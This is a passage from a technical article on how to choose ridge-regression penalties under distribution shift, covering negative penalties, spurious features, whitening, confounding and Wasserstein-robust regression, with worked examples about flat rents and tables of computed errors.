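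The cube makes negative penalties unlikely to help when there are only slightly more features than examples, because the fit is then very sensitive to noise. If γ/κ is 5/3, the SNR must exceed 40.5 when φ = 1.5, 12 when φ = 2, and 2.1 when φ = 10.

Patil and colleagues illustrate the third result with φ = 1.5, σ² = 0.01 and training inputs with equal variances. The correlation between test features falls geometrically with the distance between them. The signal is half the sum of the test covariance's first and last eigenvectors, so ‖β‖² = 0.5. If neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5, as in the paper's in-distribution simulations, γ/κ is close to 5/3, and the SNR of 50 is above the threshold of 40.5. The best λ from the equation above is then 0.03 on P and about −0.004 on Q.

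The gain in accuracy is small. The excess risk on Q is 0.2289 at λ = 0.03, 0.2237 at zero and 0.2236 at the best λ. Raising φ to 5 moves the best λ to −0.80, but the excess risk there is still 0.601, compared with 0.618 at the strength tuned on P. In both cases, tuning on P raises the excess risk by less than 3% over the best λ. The gain can be much larger when the training variances are unequal, as in the example with word counts. Patil and colleagues also report that allowing negative penalties can bring significant improvements in simulations with correlated features and no shift.

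In the MNIST experiment described earlier, the task was to predict a digit's value as a number. The best λ fell from 1.03 to −0.48 as Patil and colleagues removed more digits from the test set. When the test set had no 1s, 2s, 3s or 4s, both the preprint and the published version give the best λ as 1.44, with no minus sign, but the caption describes λ as becoming steadily more negative. Either the minus sign is missing or the trend reverses, so only the earlier values are safe to use.

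The fall in λ may come partly from regression shift, not only from the change in inputs. Leaving out digits is pure covariate shift in the sense that each remaining image keeps its label. But the value of a digit is not a linear function of its pixels, and the best linear coefficients for the digits 0, 1 and 5 to 9 differ from those for all ten.

### Regression shift needs no surplus of features

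As the single-feature examples showed, a change in the coefficients can make the best λ negative without any surplus of features. Patil and colleagues prove this for many features and low noise, on the condition that

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\mu}\right)^2\beta_j\,(\beta_{0,j}-\beta_j)>0$$

for every μ from zero upwards. A feature counts towards the condition if its effect grows in use and against it if its effect weakens or changes sign. When μ is large, the features with the highest training variance dominate the sum. With more features than examples, their theorem also requires the conditions under which the best λ on P is already negative.

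If all the variances are 1 and φ is below 1, the risk formula gives the threshold at any noise level. A slightly negative λ beats zero when

$$\frac{\beta^\top\beta_0}{\|\beta\|^2}>1+\frac{\phi}{(1-\phi)^2\,\mathrm{SNR}} .$$

With φ = 0.5 and an SNR of 50, the right-hand side is 1.04, so effects that are 5% stronger in use than in training are enough to satisfy the condition.

Patil and colleagues' simulation with doubled test coefficients uses φ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01. The table shows the excess risks for a version with equal variances and ‖β‖² = 0.5.

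| λ | Average multiplier on the true coefficients | Excess risk on P | Excess risk on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (best on P) | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.529 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| −0.04 | 1.10 | 0.027 | 0.430 |
| −0.064 (best on Q) | 1.19 | 0.083 | 0.396 |
| −0.08 | 1.29 | 0.308 | 0.516 |
| −0.085 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.33 |

The ideal multiplier is 2, but the best negative penalty reaches only 1.19, because a more negative penalty would add more error from noise than it removes. In the earlier example with a single feature, λ = −0.495 nearly doubled the coefficient, because the penalty on a well-measured feature can go much further below zero before the added noise outweighs the benefit.

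Changing λ is a poor way to make this correction. Fitting at λ = 0.01 and then doubling every coefficient gives an excess risk of 0.038 on Q, about a tenth of the lowest that any λ achieves without rescaling. Someone with good reason to expect uniformly stronger effects would do better to rescale the predictions than to change λ.

### Computing a negative penalty, and its lower limit

Most software rejects a negative λ, but the calculation is short. Start from the unpenalised fit, or from the shortest exact fit if there are more features than examples. Then split it along the perpendicular directions in which the training sample varies, and multiply the part along each direction by

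$$\frac{\hat s_j}{\hat s_j+\lambda},$$

where $\hat s_j$ is the sample variance along direction j. A negative λ makes every multiplier greater than 1, and the largest multipliers belong to the directions with the least variance, where the estimates are noisiest. If the smallest non-zero variance is 0.1, a λ of −0.09 multiplies the estimate in that direction by 10.

When there are more features than examples, numerically minimising the penalised loss fails for every negative λ. The training data do not vary in some directions, so a larger coefficient there leaves the loss unchanged, while the negative penalty lowers the total without limit. The multiplier formula avoids this by leaving those coefficients at zero. Patil and colleagues reach the same solution through the dual problem, which has one unknown per example instead of one per feature.

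λ has to stay above the negative of the smallest non-zero $\hat s_j$. For large d and n this limit is

$$\lambda_{\min}=\mu_{\min}-\frac1n\sum_j\frac{\mu_{\min}\,s_j}{s_j+\mu_{\min}},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \frac1n\sum_j\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\mu_{\min}}\right)^2=1 .$$

(The definition in the paper's main text omits $\mu_{\min}$ from the numerator of the first sum, but the appendix includes it.) At the limit, the denominator of v reaches zero and the risk becomes infinite. If every training variance is 1, the limit is $-(\sqrt\phi-1)^2$, which is −0.086 at φ = 0.5. The error in the table above more than triples between −0.064 and −0.085 because the penalty is approaching this limit.

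Earlier papers used a cruder lower limit on λ, the smallest true variance multiplied by $-(\sqrt\phi-1)^2$. A search that stops there can miss the best λ. In one simulation by Patil and colleagues with ten times as many features as examples, the best λ was below this limit even without a shift.

The range of valid negative penalties disappears when φ = 1 and grows as φ moves away from 1 in either direction. This is a problem for cross-validation when there are fewer features than examples. At φ = 0.5, five-fold cross-validation fits each model to 80% of the data, which raises φ to 0.625 and moves the lower limit on λ from −0.086 to −0.044. The best λ in the table, −0.064, is then valid for the final fit but not for the cross-validation fits used to evaluate it. With more than 1.25 times as many features as examples, fitting to less data moves the limit away from zero, so the problem doesn't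 arise.

Going past the limit may not produce an error message. A general-purpose solver will still return coefficients, but the multipliers for some low-variance directions will be negative, which reverses the effects in those directions. Cholesky factorisation, a standard way of solving such equations, is a useful check because it fails when the matrix is not positive definite. With more features than examples, the matrix to factorise is the one with a row per example.

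Before trying negative values of λ, a practitioner should compute the smallest non-zero variance in every fold and keep |λ| well below the lowest of these. If the selected λ is the most negative value on the grid, it is close to the region where the risk becomes extremely large, and λ = 0 is the safer choice unless labelled data from Q show a clear gain from the negative value.

### More data helps if the penalty suits Q

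Patil and colleagues prove the earlier claim that extra training data from P cannot hurt a model whose λ is retuned for Q (Theorem 7).

The proof replaces one ridge fit with an average of many fits to random subsets of the training data. In the limit, the average has the same risk as a single fit to all the data with a larger λ, and smaller subsets correspond to a larger λ. A larger training set makes the average less noisy at any fixed subset size, which lowers its risk on Q, and also allows larger subsets. The risk at the best subset size therefore cannot increase. The same argument shows that bagging (averaging models fitted to random subsets) with unpenalised fits can reproduce the effect of a positive penalty but never a negative one.

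Theorem 8, which covers features with equal variance and a positive λ, shows why the claim fails for a fixed λ even when P and Q are the same. As φ rises, bias increases throughout, while variance increases until φ = 1 + λ and then decreases. (The theorem's statement swaps the terms "bias" and "variance", but its proof uses them correctly.) If the labels are noisy enough, the drop in variance outweighs the rise in bias, and over that range a model with less data has a lower risk.

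The table below gives the formulas' values for 1,000 features of variance 1, with ‖β‖² = 1 and an SNR of 1. On Q, the average variance is still 1, but the directions that carry the signal have a tenth of their training variance, so κ/γ is 10.

| Training examples | P, λ fixed at 0.1 | P, λ tuned on P | Q, λ tuned on P | Q, λ tuned on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.181 | 0.099 |
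| 500 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 0.232 | 0.098 |
| 909 | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0.271 | 0.095 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.260 | 0.090 |

When λ is tuned on P, nearly four times as much data lowers the error on P from 0.88 to 0.64 and raises it on Q from 0.181 to 0.271. More data calls for a smaller λ on P, and the smaller λ lets in noise that Q magnifies. In this setting, the error on Q is

$$\|\beta\|^2\,\frac{\gamma\mu^2+\kappa\mu}{(1+\mu)^2},$$

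which can rise with extra data only if κ/γ exceeds 2. Predicting zero for every case would give an error of 0.1 on Q, so every model tuned on P in the table does worse than no model at all.

Theorem 7 gives no guarantee to someone who tunes λ in the usual way, because it assumes the oracle λ, which minimises the true risk on Q. Patil and colleagues mention one data-driven method with guarantees for low-dimensional problems, but leave open whether it works when there are as many features as examples. Their MNIST experiment also used the oracle λ. The error fell steadily as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images, under five increasingly severe shifts.

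If performance on Q gets worse after a team adds training data from P and retunes λ, the team should check λ before concluding that the new data caused the problem. A quick test is to refit the model on the larger data set with the old, larger λ. If performance on Q recovers, the retuned penalty was too weak.

### Wider models and tuning on the wrong distribution

Adding features can do similar damage. Using the random-feature model described earlier, Tripuraneni and colleagues compared tuning λ on P with tuning it on Q as the number of random features grew. The error on Q never rose when λ was tuned on Q, but tuning on P left a peak in the curve. This pattern, in which the error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, is known as double descent. They observed these results in the risk formulas but did not prove them as theorems.

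In the model of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the best λ can depend on Q even though the signal has no preferred direction. This is consistent with the result for isotropic signals, because the signal here is isotropic in the original inputs, while the ridge penalty acts on the coefficients of the random features. A finite number of random features can only approximate the true relation, and the best coefficients for that approximation depend on the input distribution, so a covariate shift changes them. As noted earlier, this dependence on Q disappears with infinitely many features. The best λ can be negative there too, because the nonlinearity in the features adds implicit regularisation.

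A larger λ normally means more bias. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that when the overall scale of the inputs changes, as with brighter images or a sensor with higher gain, the bias on Q can instead fall and rise again as λ or the number of features varies. This happens only with a nonlinear model. They interpret it as a rescaling of the coefficients that the model has effectively learned, so extra shrinkage can cancel an effect that has become too strong. If the change of scale comes from the equipment alone, recalibrating the inputs to their training scale removes the need for λ to compensate.

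When choosing width and λ together, relying on in-distribution validation to pick a model with about as many features as training examples is risky. If the width is fixed, a few labelled examples from Q are most useful when these two numbers are close, because the values of λ tuned on P and on Q can differ most there.

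## Features whose link with the label changes

A spurious feature correlates with the label in training but does not determine it, so the correlation may vanish or reverse in a new domain. A strong penalty does not always protect against such features. In ridge regression, a larger λ shrinks the coefficients overall but can move weight onto the spurious feature.

### Two correlated features

Suppose rent depends only on floor area, and landlords post more photographs of larger flats. Let x be the floor area and y the number of photographs, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. (In this section y is a feature, not the label.) The label equals x exactly. With unlimited training data, ridge regression gives the two features the weights

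$$w_x=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_y=\frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

At λ = 0 the weights are 1 and 0, which is correct in every district. Any positive penalty pulls $w_x$ below 1 and leaves part of the rent unexplained. The number of photographs correlates with that part, so some weight on y reduces the training error. Splitting the weight also reduces the penalty, because two coefficients of 0.5 have half the sum of squares of a single coefficient of 1. The weight on y peaks at $\lambda=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, then declines as the penalty shrinks both coefficients towards zero.

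The table uses ρ = 0.8. In the "unrelated photographs" district, the number of photographs is unrelated to floor area. In the "identical flats" district, every flat has the average floor area and only the number of photographs varies.

| λ | $w_x$ | $w_y$ | Error on P | Error, unrelated photographs | Error, identical flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.040 |
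| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.184 | 0.411 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.004 |

With identical flats, the error rises and then falls as λ grows, even though training data are unlimited and rent still equals floor area. The earlier result that a larger penalty can only increase the error under these conditions does not apply, because it required P and Q to share their eigenvectors. Here the eigenvectors on P are the sum and difference of the two features, while Q varies only along y.

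Even as $w_y$ declines at large λ, the model relies more on photographs relative to floor area, because the ratio $w_y/w_x=\lambda\rho/(1+\lambda-\rho^2)$ keeps rising towards ρ. A classifier that predicts whether a flat is larger than average uses only the sign of the score, so its predictions depend only on this ratio. If the features are Gaussian and ridge regression fits labels of ±1, the classifier's error in the district with unrelated photographs is 9% at λ = 0.2, 15% at 0.6 and 21% at 10.

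The model's reliance on the spurious feature also depends on the feature's units. At λ = 0.2, a change of one standard deviation in y moves the prediction by 0.20. If y had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same correlation with floor area, a change of one standard deviation would move the prediction by 0.0065, because the model would need a large coefficient to use y, and the penalty on that coefficient would be heavy.

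### Measuring reliance in high dimensions

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend this analysis to many core and many spurious features. They combine the core part of one example with the spurious part of another, such as a truck with the background from a photograph of a boat. Their measure $\mathcal C$ is the covariance between the model's output on the combined input and the label of the example that supplied the background. A model whose output does not depend on the background has $\mathcal C=0$. In the rent example, $\mathcal C=\rho w_y$, which peaks at 0.20.

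Let Σ be the covariance matrix of all the features and θ the true coefficients, which are zero for every spurious feature. For Gaussian inputs and a number of features proportional to the number of examples, Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli states that $\mathcal C$ is close to

$$\theta^\top\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}P_y\,\Sigma\theta .$$

$\mu$ is the effective penalty from the previous section, and $P_y$ keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the others to zero. The vector $(\Sigma+\mu I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta$ contains the average ridge coefficients, and $\Sigma\theta$ contains each feature's covariance with the label. The formula multiplies each spurious feature's average coefficient by its covariance with the label and adds up the products.

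With no penalty and at least as many examples as features, $\mathcal C$ averages zero over the label noise. For small penalties, Bombari and Mondelli prove an upper bound proportional to μ, which depends on two properties of the spurious features:

- Their conditional covariance, which describes how much they still vary once we know the core features. The bound is larger when this variation is small.
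- Their largest eigenvalue, which is high when most of their variation lies in a few directions, as with a uniform blue background. The paper treats this as a measure of how simple the spurious pattern is.

In the rent example the bound becomes $\mu\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Its slope, which equals the slope of $\mathcal C$ at μ = 0, is 1.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and 9.3 for 0.95. A feature that nearly duplicates a core feature therefore gains weight at very small penalties.

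Another bound, proportional to 1/μ, forces $\mathcal C$ back to zero under very strong penalties. This happens because the whole output shrinks.

### In-distribution tuning selects a λ where reliance is still rising

When the training labels are noisy, some penalty lowers the loss on P, but it also makes the model use the spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli prove (Proposition 5.3) that the λ with the lowest in-distribution loss lies in a range where $\mathcal C$ is positive and increasing with λ. The result assumes uncorrelated core features of variance 1 and enough examples per feature.

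The number of examples the condition requires depends on the eigenvalues of Σ. The paper's Gaussian simulations use 400 core features, 400 spurious features and usually 2,000 examples. With the same covariances and noise level, the condition would require about 230,000 examples. The table below shows that the conclusion can still hold with far fewer. Its values come from a new calculation for 2,000 examples, which combines the paper's formulas with the risk formula of Patil and colleagues. The core and spurious parts of each input are independent on Q, and the losses exclude label noise.

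| λ | $\mathcal C$ | Loss on P | Loss on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.033 (best on Q) | 0.12 | 0.134 | 0.277 |
| 0.104 (best on P) | 0.23 | 0.124 | 0.332 |
| 0.57 (peak of $\mathcal C$) | 0.34 | 0.161 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The best λ on P is about three times the best λ on Q. Using P's best λ on Q raises the loss by 20%. This is almost exactly the loss with no penalty, because the benefit of reducing noise and the harm from the added bias happen to cancel.

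### Lower measured reliance does not mean lower error

The table also shows that $\mathcal C$ is a poor guide for choosing λ. As λ increases from 0 to 0.033, $\mathcal C$ rises, but the loss on Q falls because the penalty removes more noise than it adds bias. As λ increases from 0.57 to 10, $\mathcal C$ falls by two-thirds, but the loss on Q rises by half because the penalty also shrinks the useful core coefficient.

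Bombari and Mondelli connect $\mathcal C$ to out-of-distribution loss through the lower bound $2-2\sqrt{1-\mathcal C^2}$. But the bound assumes that the model's predictions have variance 1 on Q, and changing λ changes that variance. In the rent example with unrelated photographs, the variance drops from 0.22 at λ = 1 to 0.012 at λ = 10. If we rescale the predictions to variance 1 at each λ, $\mathcal C$ rises from 0.41 to 0.49 between these two strengths instead of falling, and the error rises from 0.28 to 0.42.

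The paper's plots of out-of-distribution loss hold λ at 1 and vary the data. In these plots, the loss and $\mathcal C$ follow a similar trend. This supports using $\mathcal C$ to compare data sets at one regularisation strength, but the plots don't show whether it can be used to compare strengths on one data set.

### Coloured digits, boats and trucks

For a test on images, Bombari and Mondelli took 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST and coloured most of the zeros blue and most of the ones red. (The paper's appendix implies a correlation of 0.87 between digit and colour, but a figure caption implies 0.97.) Around λ = 0.1, the linear model's test loss fell as λ grew, but its reliance on colour, $\mathcal C$, rose and kept rising until λ was about 10.

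The CIFAR-10 experiment used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks, with the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the surrounding frame as the spurious one. The researchers kept λ at 1 and added white noise to the frame, which spreads its variation over more directions. With more noise, the model relied less on the frame and its in-distribution loss rose, so the frame had been helping the model predict on P.

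They attribute the change to the frame's spectrum. But white noise also makes the frame less informative about the object in the centre, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. In the rent example, where the correlation can stay fixed, the variance of the spurious feature matters by itself.

### Wide models keep a penalty at λ = 0

For a linear model with more examples than features, someone worried about a spurious feature could simply remove the penalty. This does not work for very wide models. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the random-feature model described earlier, with far more random features than examples, predicts almost the same values as a linear ridge model with penalty

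$$\tilde\lambda=r\,\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{b^2p}\,\lambda .$$

Here d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples, and p is the number of random features. b is the strength of the nonlinearity's linear part, and r is the energy of the rest of the nonlinearity relative to b². Setting λ to zero does not remove the first term.

On the Gaussian data with λ = 0, the equivalent linear penalty is about 0.05 for tanh and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function. Theorem 1 gives corresponding values of $\mathcal C$ of roughly 0.16 and 0.02. In the simulations, the tanh model clearly relied on the spurious features, while the nearly linear one hardly used them.

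A two-layer network also kept substantial spurious correlations on the coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, even when trained with almost no regularisation. Turning off the penalty therefore does not remove a shortcut from a wide network.

### Whitening, and when the penalty removes spurious directions

The problem in the rent example comes from how the penalty treats correlated features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a squared penalty penalises the use of low-variance directions more heavily. A spurious feature with a large variance therefore has an advantage over a core feature with a small one. Whitening the inputs, which removes all correlations between them and gives every direction variance 1, eliminates this advantage.

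With whitened inputs and unlimited data, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised coefficients by 1/(1 + λ). In the rent model, photographs therefore get a weight of exactly 0 at any λ, and the other feature gets 1/(1 + λ). Standardising each feature separately would not achieve this, because both features in the example already have variance 1.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on 1,000 simulated examples in which a spurious feature, with five times the scale of the core feature, mostly agreed with the label. In the test data, the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. Logistic regression on the original inputs relied heavily on the spurious feature. When there were fewer noise features than examples, logistic regression on the whitened inputs was nearly perfectly accurate, even in the worst group.

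Whitening can greatly magnify directions that hardly vary and contain mostly noise. The problem is worst when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce it by estimating the covariance matrix with a method that adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

A ridge penalty on the original inputs suppresses low-variance directions most, which sometimes removes a spurious signal. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied linear probes, which are regressions from a neural network's internal activations to some quantity of interest. Along each principal component, the probe's weight is the component's covariance with the target divided by the component's variance plus λ. If a direction has no real relation to a target of variance 1, its chance covariance in a sample of 8,000 is typically its standard deviation divided by 89. For a standard deviation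 of 0.01, the unpenalised weight is about 1.1. With λ = 1.25 (converted from a summed loss), which they selected for the larger of their two models, the weight is about 0.0001.

That larger model was the language model Llama-2-7B, and the target was a person's birth year. Emneby and colleagues replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards that person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no replacement. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained on such replacements reached 6.4. Increasing λ improved performance up to a point, then worsened it.

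They chose λ to minimise the same error they report, so the ridge probe's figure is somewhat optimistic, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. So whether a penalty helps against a spurious direction depends partly on how much the direction varies. Low-variance directions lose weight first, while a high-variance one can gain weight from features that the penalty shrinks.

There is less evidence from larger networks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares training methods that use masks to mark irrelevant parts of the input. On the DecoyDERM data set, independence from spurious features was highly correlated with weight decay, and less so with the share of training examples that had masks. This makes weight decay worth tuning on such data, but we cannot predict from it which spurious features a given decay will suppress.

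### When a hidden cause inflates the coefficients

In the rent example with photographs, the unpenalised fit was right everywhere. Suppose the agency wants to know how much more rent it could charge after renovating kitchens. Landlords in quiet streets renovate more often and tenants pay extra for quiet, but nobody has recorded the noise level. On standardised inputs, the regression gives renovation a coefficient of 2, but the effect of renovating is only 1. The noise level is a confounder, an unobserved cause of both the feature (renovation) and the label (rent).

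The right coefficient for predicting rents is 2 when landlords decide whether to renovate their kitchens, and 1 when the agency decides. In the second case, the one-feature formula for regression shift gives a best λ close to 1, however many flats the agency adds to the training set.

In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) argues that penalties used against overfitting can also reduce error from confounding, for many features at once. Least squares returns the true effects plus an error term. This term comes from correlations between the features and the noise, which arise by chance in ordinary overfitting but are real under confounding. In the model he studies, many independent hidden sources influence both the features and the label through random coefficients. The error term then has the same distribution in both cases, with the number of hidden sources in place of the number of training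 examples, so a penalty that reduces one error also reduces the other.

Cross-validation cannot find that penalty because the held-out examples contain the same confounding as the training examples. With plenty of data, it selects almost no penalty. Janzing's method, ConCorr, instead estimates how much of the squared length of the coefficient vector is due to confounding, and increases λ until the squared length has fallen by that share. Under the random model, confounding produces large coefficients mainly in directions where the features vary little, and the estimate relies on this pattern.

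Janzing simulated data with 30 features, 30 hidden sources and 1,000 examples. A run counted as a success if the relative error in the coefficients was at least 0.05 lower than both the error with no penalty and the error with all coefficients set to zero. It counted as a failure if the error was 0.05 higher than either. For ridge regression, ConCorr succeeded in 69% of runs and failed in 8%, while cross-validation succeeded in 8% and failed in 56%. Without confounding and with 50 examples, ConCorr succeeded in 63% of runs and cross-validation in 65%.

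Real data with known effects are scarce. In one test, a light sensor faced a screen showing a nine-pixel webcam image, while randomly driven lamps affected both the camera and the sensor. ConCorr clearly improved the estimated effects in three of twelve cases and made none worse. In another test, Janzing predicted the taste of red wine from its ingredients after hiding the alcohol content. Assuming the regression that includes alcohol shows the true effects, ridge regression reduced the relative error from about 0.8 to 0.45.

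He asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions and does not claim that strong regularisation solves causal inference. In practice, ConCorr's answer also depends on whether the user rescales the features, and there is no general rule for when to do so.

### How much stronger the causal penalty should be

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, work out the best causal λ for ridge regression on uncorrelated features of equal variance. Let β be the true effects and $\tilde\beta$ the coefficients that regression would find with unlimited data. Their confounding strength is

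$$\zeta=\frac{(\tilde\beta-\beta)^\top\tilde\beta}{\|\tilde\beta\|^2}.$$

ζ is 0 without confounding and 0.5 in the kitchen example. The best λ for predicting the effect of interventions is provably larger than the best λ on P exactly when ζ is positive. With unlimited data, the best λ for interventions equals ζ/(1 − ζ) for ζ between 0 and 1. If ζ is 1 or more, this λ is infinite, and learning from the observed data does harm.

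The next table uses their model with half as many features as examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, which makes the best λ on P 0.10. The effects are perpendicular to the confounding, and the total signal $\|\tilde\beta\|^2$ is 1. The errors are newly calculated and exclude the part that no linear model can remove.

| ζ | Best λ, unlimited data | Best causal λ | Error at best causal λ | Error at λ = 0.10 | Error when predicting zero |
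|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Tuning on P does little harm at ζ = 0.2, but at ζ = 0.5 the tuned model is no better than predicting zero for every intervention. This threshold does not depend on the sample size or the noise. If a is the average shrinkage factor at the best λ on P, the tuned model's causal error is $\|\beta\|^2+(2\zeta-1)\,a\,\|\tilde\beta\|^2$, which is below $\|\beta\|^2$, the error of predicting zero, only when ζ < 0.5.

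Confounding can also hide an effect. If landlords renovate kitchens mainly in noisy streets, to make up for the noise, the regression coefficient is too small and ζ is negative. The best causal λ is then lower than the best λ on P. Vankadara and colleagues also show when it is zero or negative. With fewer features than examples, their condition matches the threshold in the previous section for effects that are stronger in use than in training. When the aspect ratio φ (features divided by examples) is above 1, the condition is

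$$-\zeta\cdot\mathrm{SNR}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\right)^2 .$$

With twice as many features as examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 50, effects 8% stronger than the regression coefficients are enough.

They consider values of ζ between 0 and 1 the most relevant in practice. This range follows from assuming that the true effects and the confounding are unrelated, which makes their vectors almost perpendicular in high dimensions. The assumption fails when landlords renovate to compensate for noise, so knowing how people made their decisions matters more here than the general theorem.

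Estimating ζ is the main obstacle. ConCorr cannot estimate it when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is the case the formulas above cover, because it needs some directions to vary less than others. With unequal variances, Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* that the estimator is generally not consistent in high dimensions, so it may not approach the true value as the amount of data grows. They derive a consistent version, but estimating confounding from such data always requires an assumption about how effects and confounding relate. A small experiment, such as renovating a random selection of kitchens, would give the agency more reliable evidence than either estimator.

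### Would the unpenalised fit be right in the new domain?

Whether the advice is to penalise less or more depends on whether the unpenalised coefficients would be right on Q given enough data. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the training data include every core feature, measured without error. The unpenalised coefficients are then right on Q apart from noise, and a penalty is useful only for reducing that noise. Under confounding, they are wrong on Q however much data there is, and a penalty can bring them closer to the right values.

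We can turn this into a calculation. Let β now be the unpenalised coefficients with unlimited data from P, and β₀ the best coefficients on Q. A small penalty changes β by about $-\lambda\Sigma_P^{-1}\beta$, so it lowers the error on Q if

$$(\beta-\beta_0)^\top\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{-1}\beta>0 .$$

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances on both P and Q, this is the condition ζ > 0. When β = β₀, the expression is zero, and only noise in finite data can justify a penalty.

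An unpenalised fit can be wrong in a way that a penalty makes worse. Suppose landlords estimate the floor area they advertise, with an error variance of 0.2. The number of photographs then carries information about the true area that the advertised area lacks. With ρ = 0.8 and no penalty, the model gives advertised area a weight of 0.64 and the number of photographs a weight of 0.29.

| Model | Error on P | Error, unrelated photographs |
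|---|---|---|
| Both features, λ = 0 | 0.129 | 0.292 |
| Both features, λ = 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.366 |
| Both features, λ = −0.18 (best on Q) | 0.171 | 0.182 |
| Advertised area only, λ = 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

On Q the ideal coefficients are 0.83 on advertised area and 0 on photographs. A positive λ moves both in the wrong direction, to 0.54 and 0.31 at λ = 0.2. A negative λ moves them in the right direction, but at λ = −0.18 the coefficient on area has already overshot to 0.92, while the coefficient on photographs is still 0.08. Whitening does not help, because it preserves the ratio between the two coefficients. Dropping the photographs gives a lower error on Q than any value of λ, but raises the error on P.

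If the agency only suspects that the link between photographs and the label will change, it can penalise that feature alone. Increasing this penalty moves the model gradually from the first row of the table to the last. When the recorded floor area is exact, the penalty does no harm, because the unpenalised weight on photographs is already zero. If nobody knows which feature is spurious but the training data have group labels, the agency can instead train the model to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group.

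Dropping a feature does not always remove its information. The length of an advertisement, for example, may reveal how many photographs it has. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports experiments in which models could still use spurious information after regularisation meant to suppress it, especially when the shortcut correlated with other inputs or with the output. Before relying on the reduced model, the agency can try to predict the number of photographs from the remaining features. Any features that contribute to that prediction but have no plausible effect on rent should be dropped too.

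## Guarding against the worst group or the worst nearby distribution

Dropping a feature requires knowing which feature's relationship with the label will change. An agency that doesn't know this may still be able to limit the possibilities. It may know that no flat's recorded features will be far off, or that the new district will be a mixture of the kinds of flat it already has. It can then choose the model with the lowest worst-case error within that limit. This method is equivalent to penalised regression when the limit is on how far off the features can be. With a limit on the mixture of groups, however, a strong penalty helps only if the training objective also changes.

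### A penalty as protection against moved features

Take the training sample and change the features of each flat, leaving its rent alone. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new data is the root-mean-square distance that the flats move, under the matching of old flats to new ones that keeps this distance smallest. The ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of the training sample. (ρ was a correlation in the previous section.)

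Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove that for any linear model the largest root mean squared error (RMSE) in the ball is

$$\max_{Q\text{ in the ball}}\mathrm{RMSE}_Q(\beta)=\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{train}}(\beta)+\rho\,\|\beta\|_2 .$$

(They write δ for ρ².) Let $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta$ be the error on flat i. Moving its features by $v_i$ changes the error to $r_i-v_i^\top\beta$, a change of at most $\|v_i\|\|\beta\|$. The root mean square of a sum is never more than the sum of the root mean squares, so the RMSE cannot exceed the right-hand side. The choice

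$$v_i=-\rho\,\frac{r_i}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{train}}}\,\frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|}$$

reaches that limit, because it multiplies every error by the same factor. Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as minimising the training RMSE plus a penalty.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had earlier used the same argument in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), with a separate limit $c_j$ on the root-mean-square change in each feature. This gives the weighted ℓ1 penalty $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$. A single limit on all the changes together gives the Euclidean norm again. For logistic regression, Blanchet and colleagues measure distance by the average move and obtain the average log loss plus the radius times the norm.

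The penalty here is the norm, not its square, and the loss is the RMSE, not its square. Comparing the slopes of the two objectives shows that the robust fit is also the ridge fit with

$$\lambda=\rho\,\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{train}}}{\|\hat\beta\|},$$

provided neither the fitted coefficients nor the training error is zero. Anyone with a ridge fit can turn this around and calculate the radius that its λ protects against.

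Suppose floor area has variance 1 in the training sample, and the unpenalised fit gives it a coefficient of 1 and has an RMSE of 0.5. Solving for the robust fit at several radii gives the following values.

| Radius ρ | Robust coefficient | Equivalent λ | Training RMSE | Worst RMSE in the ball | Same, unpenalised fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
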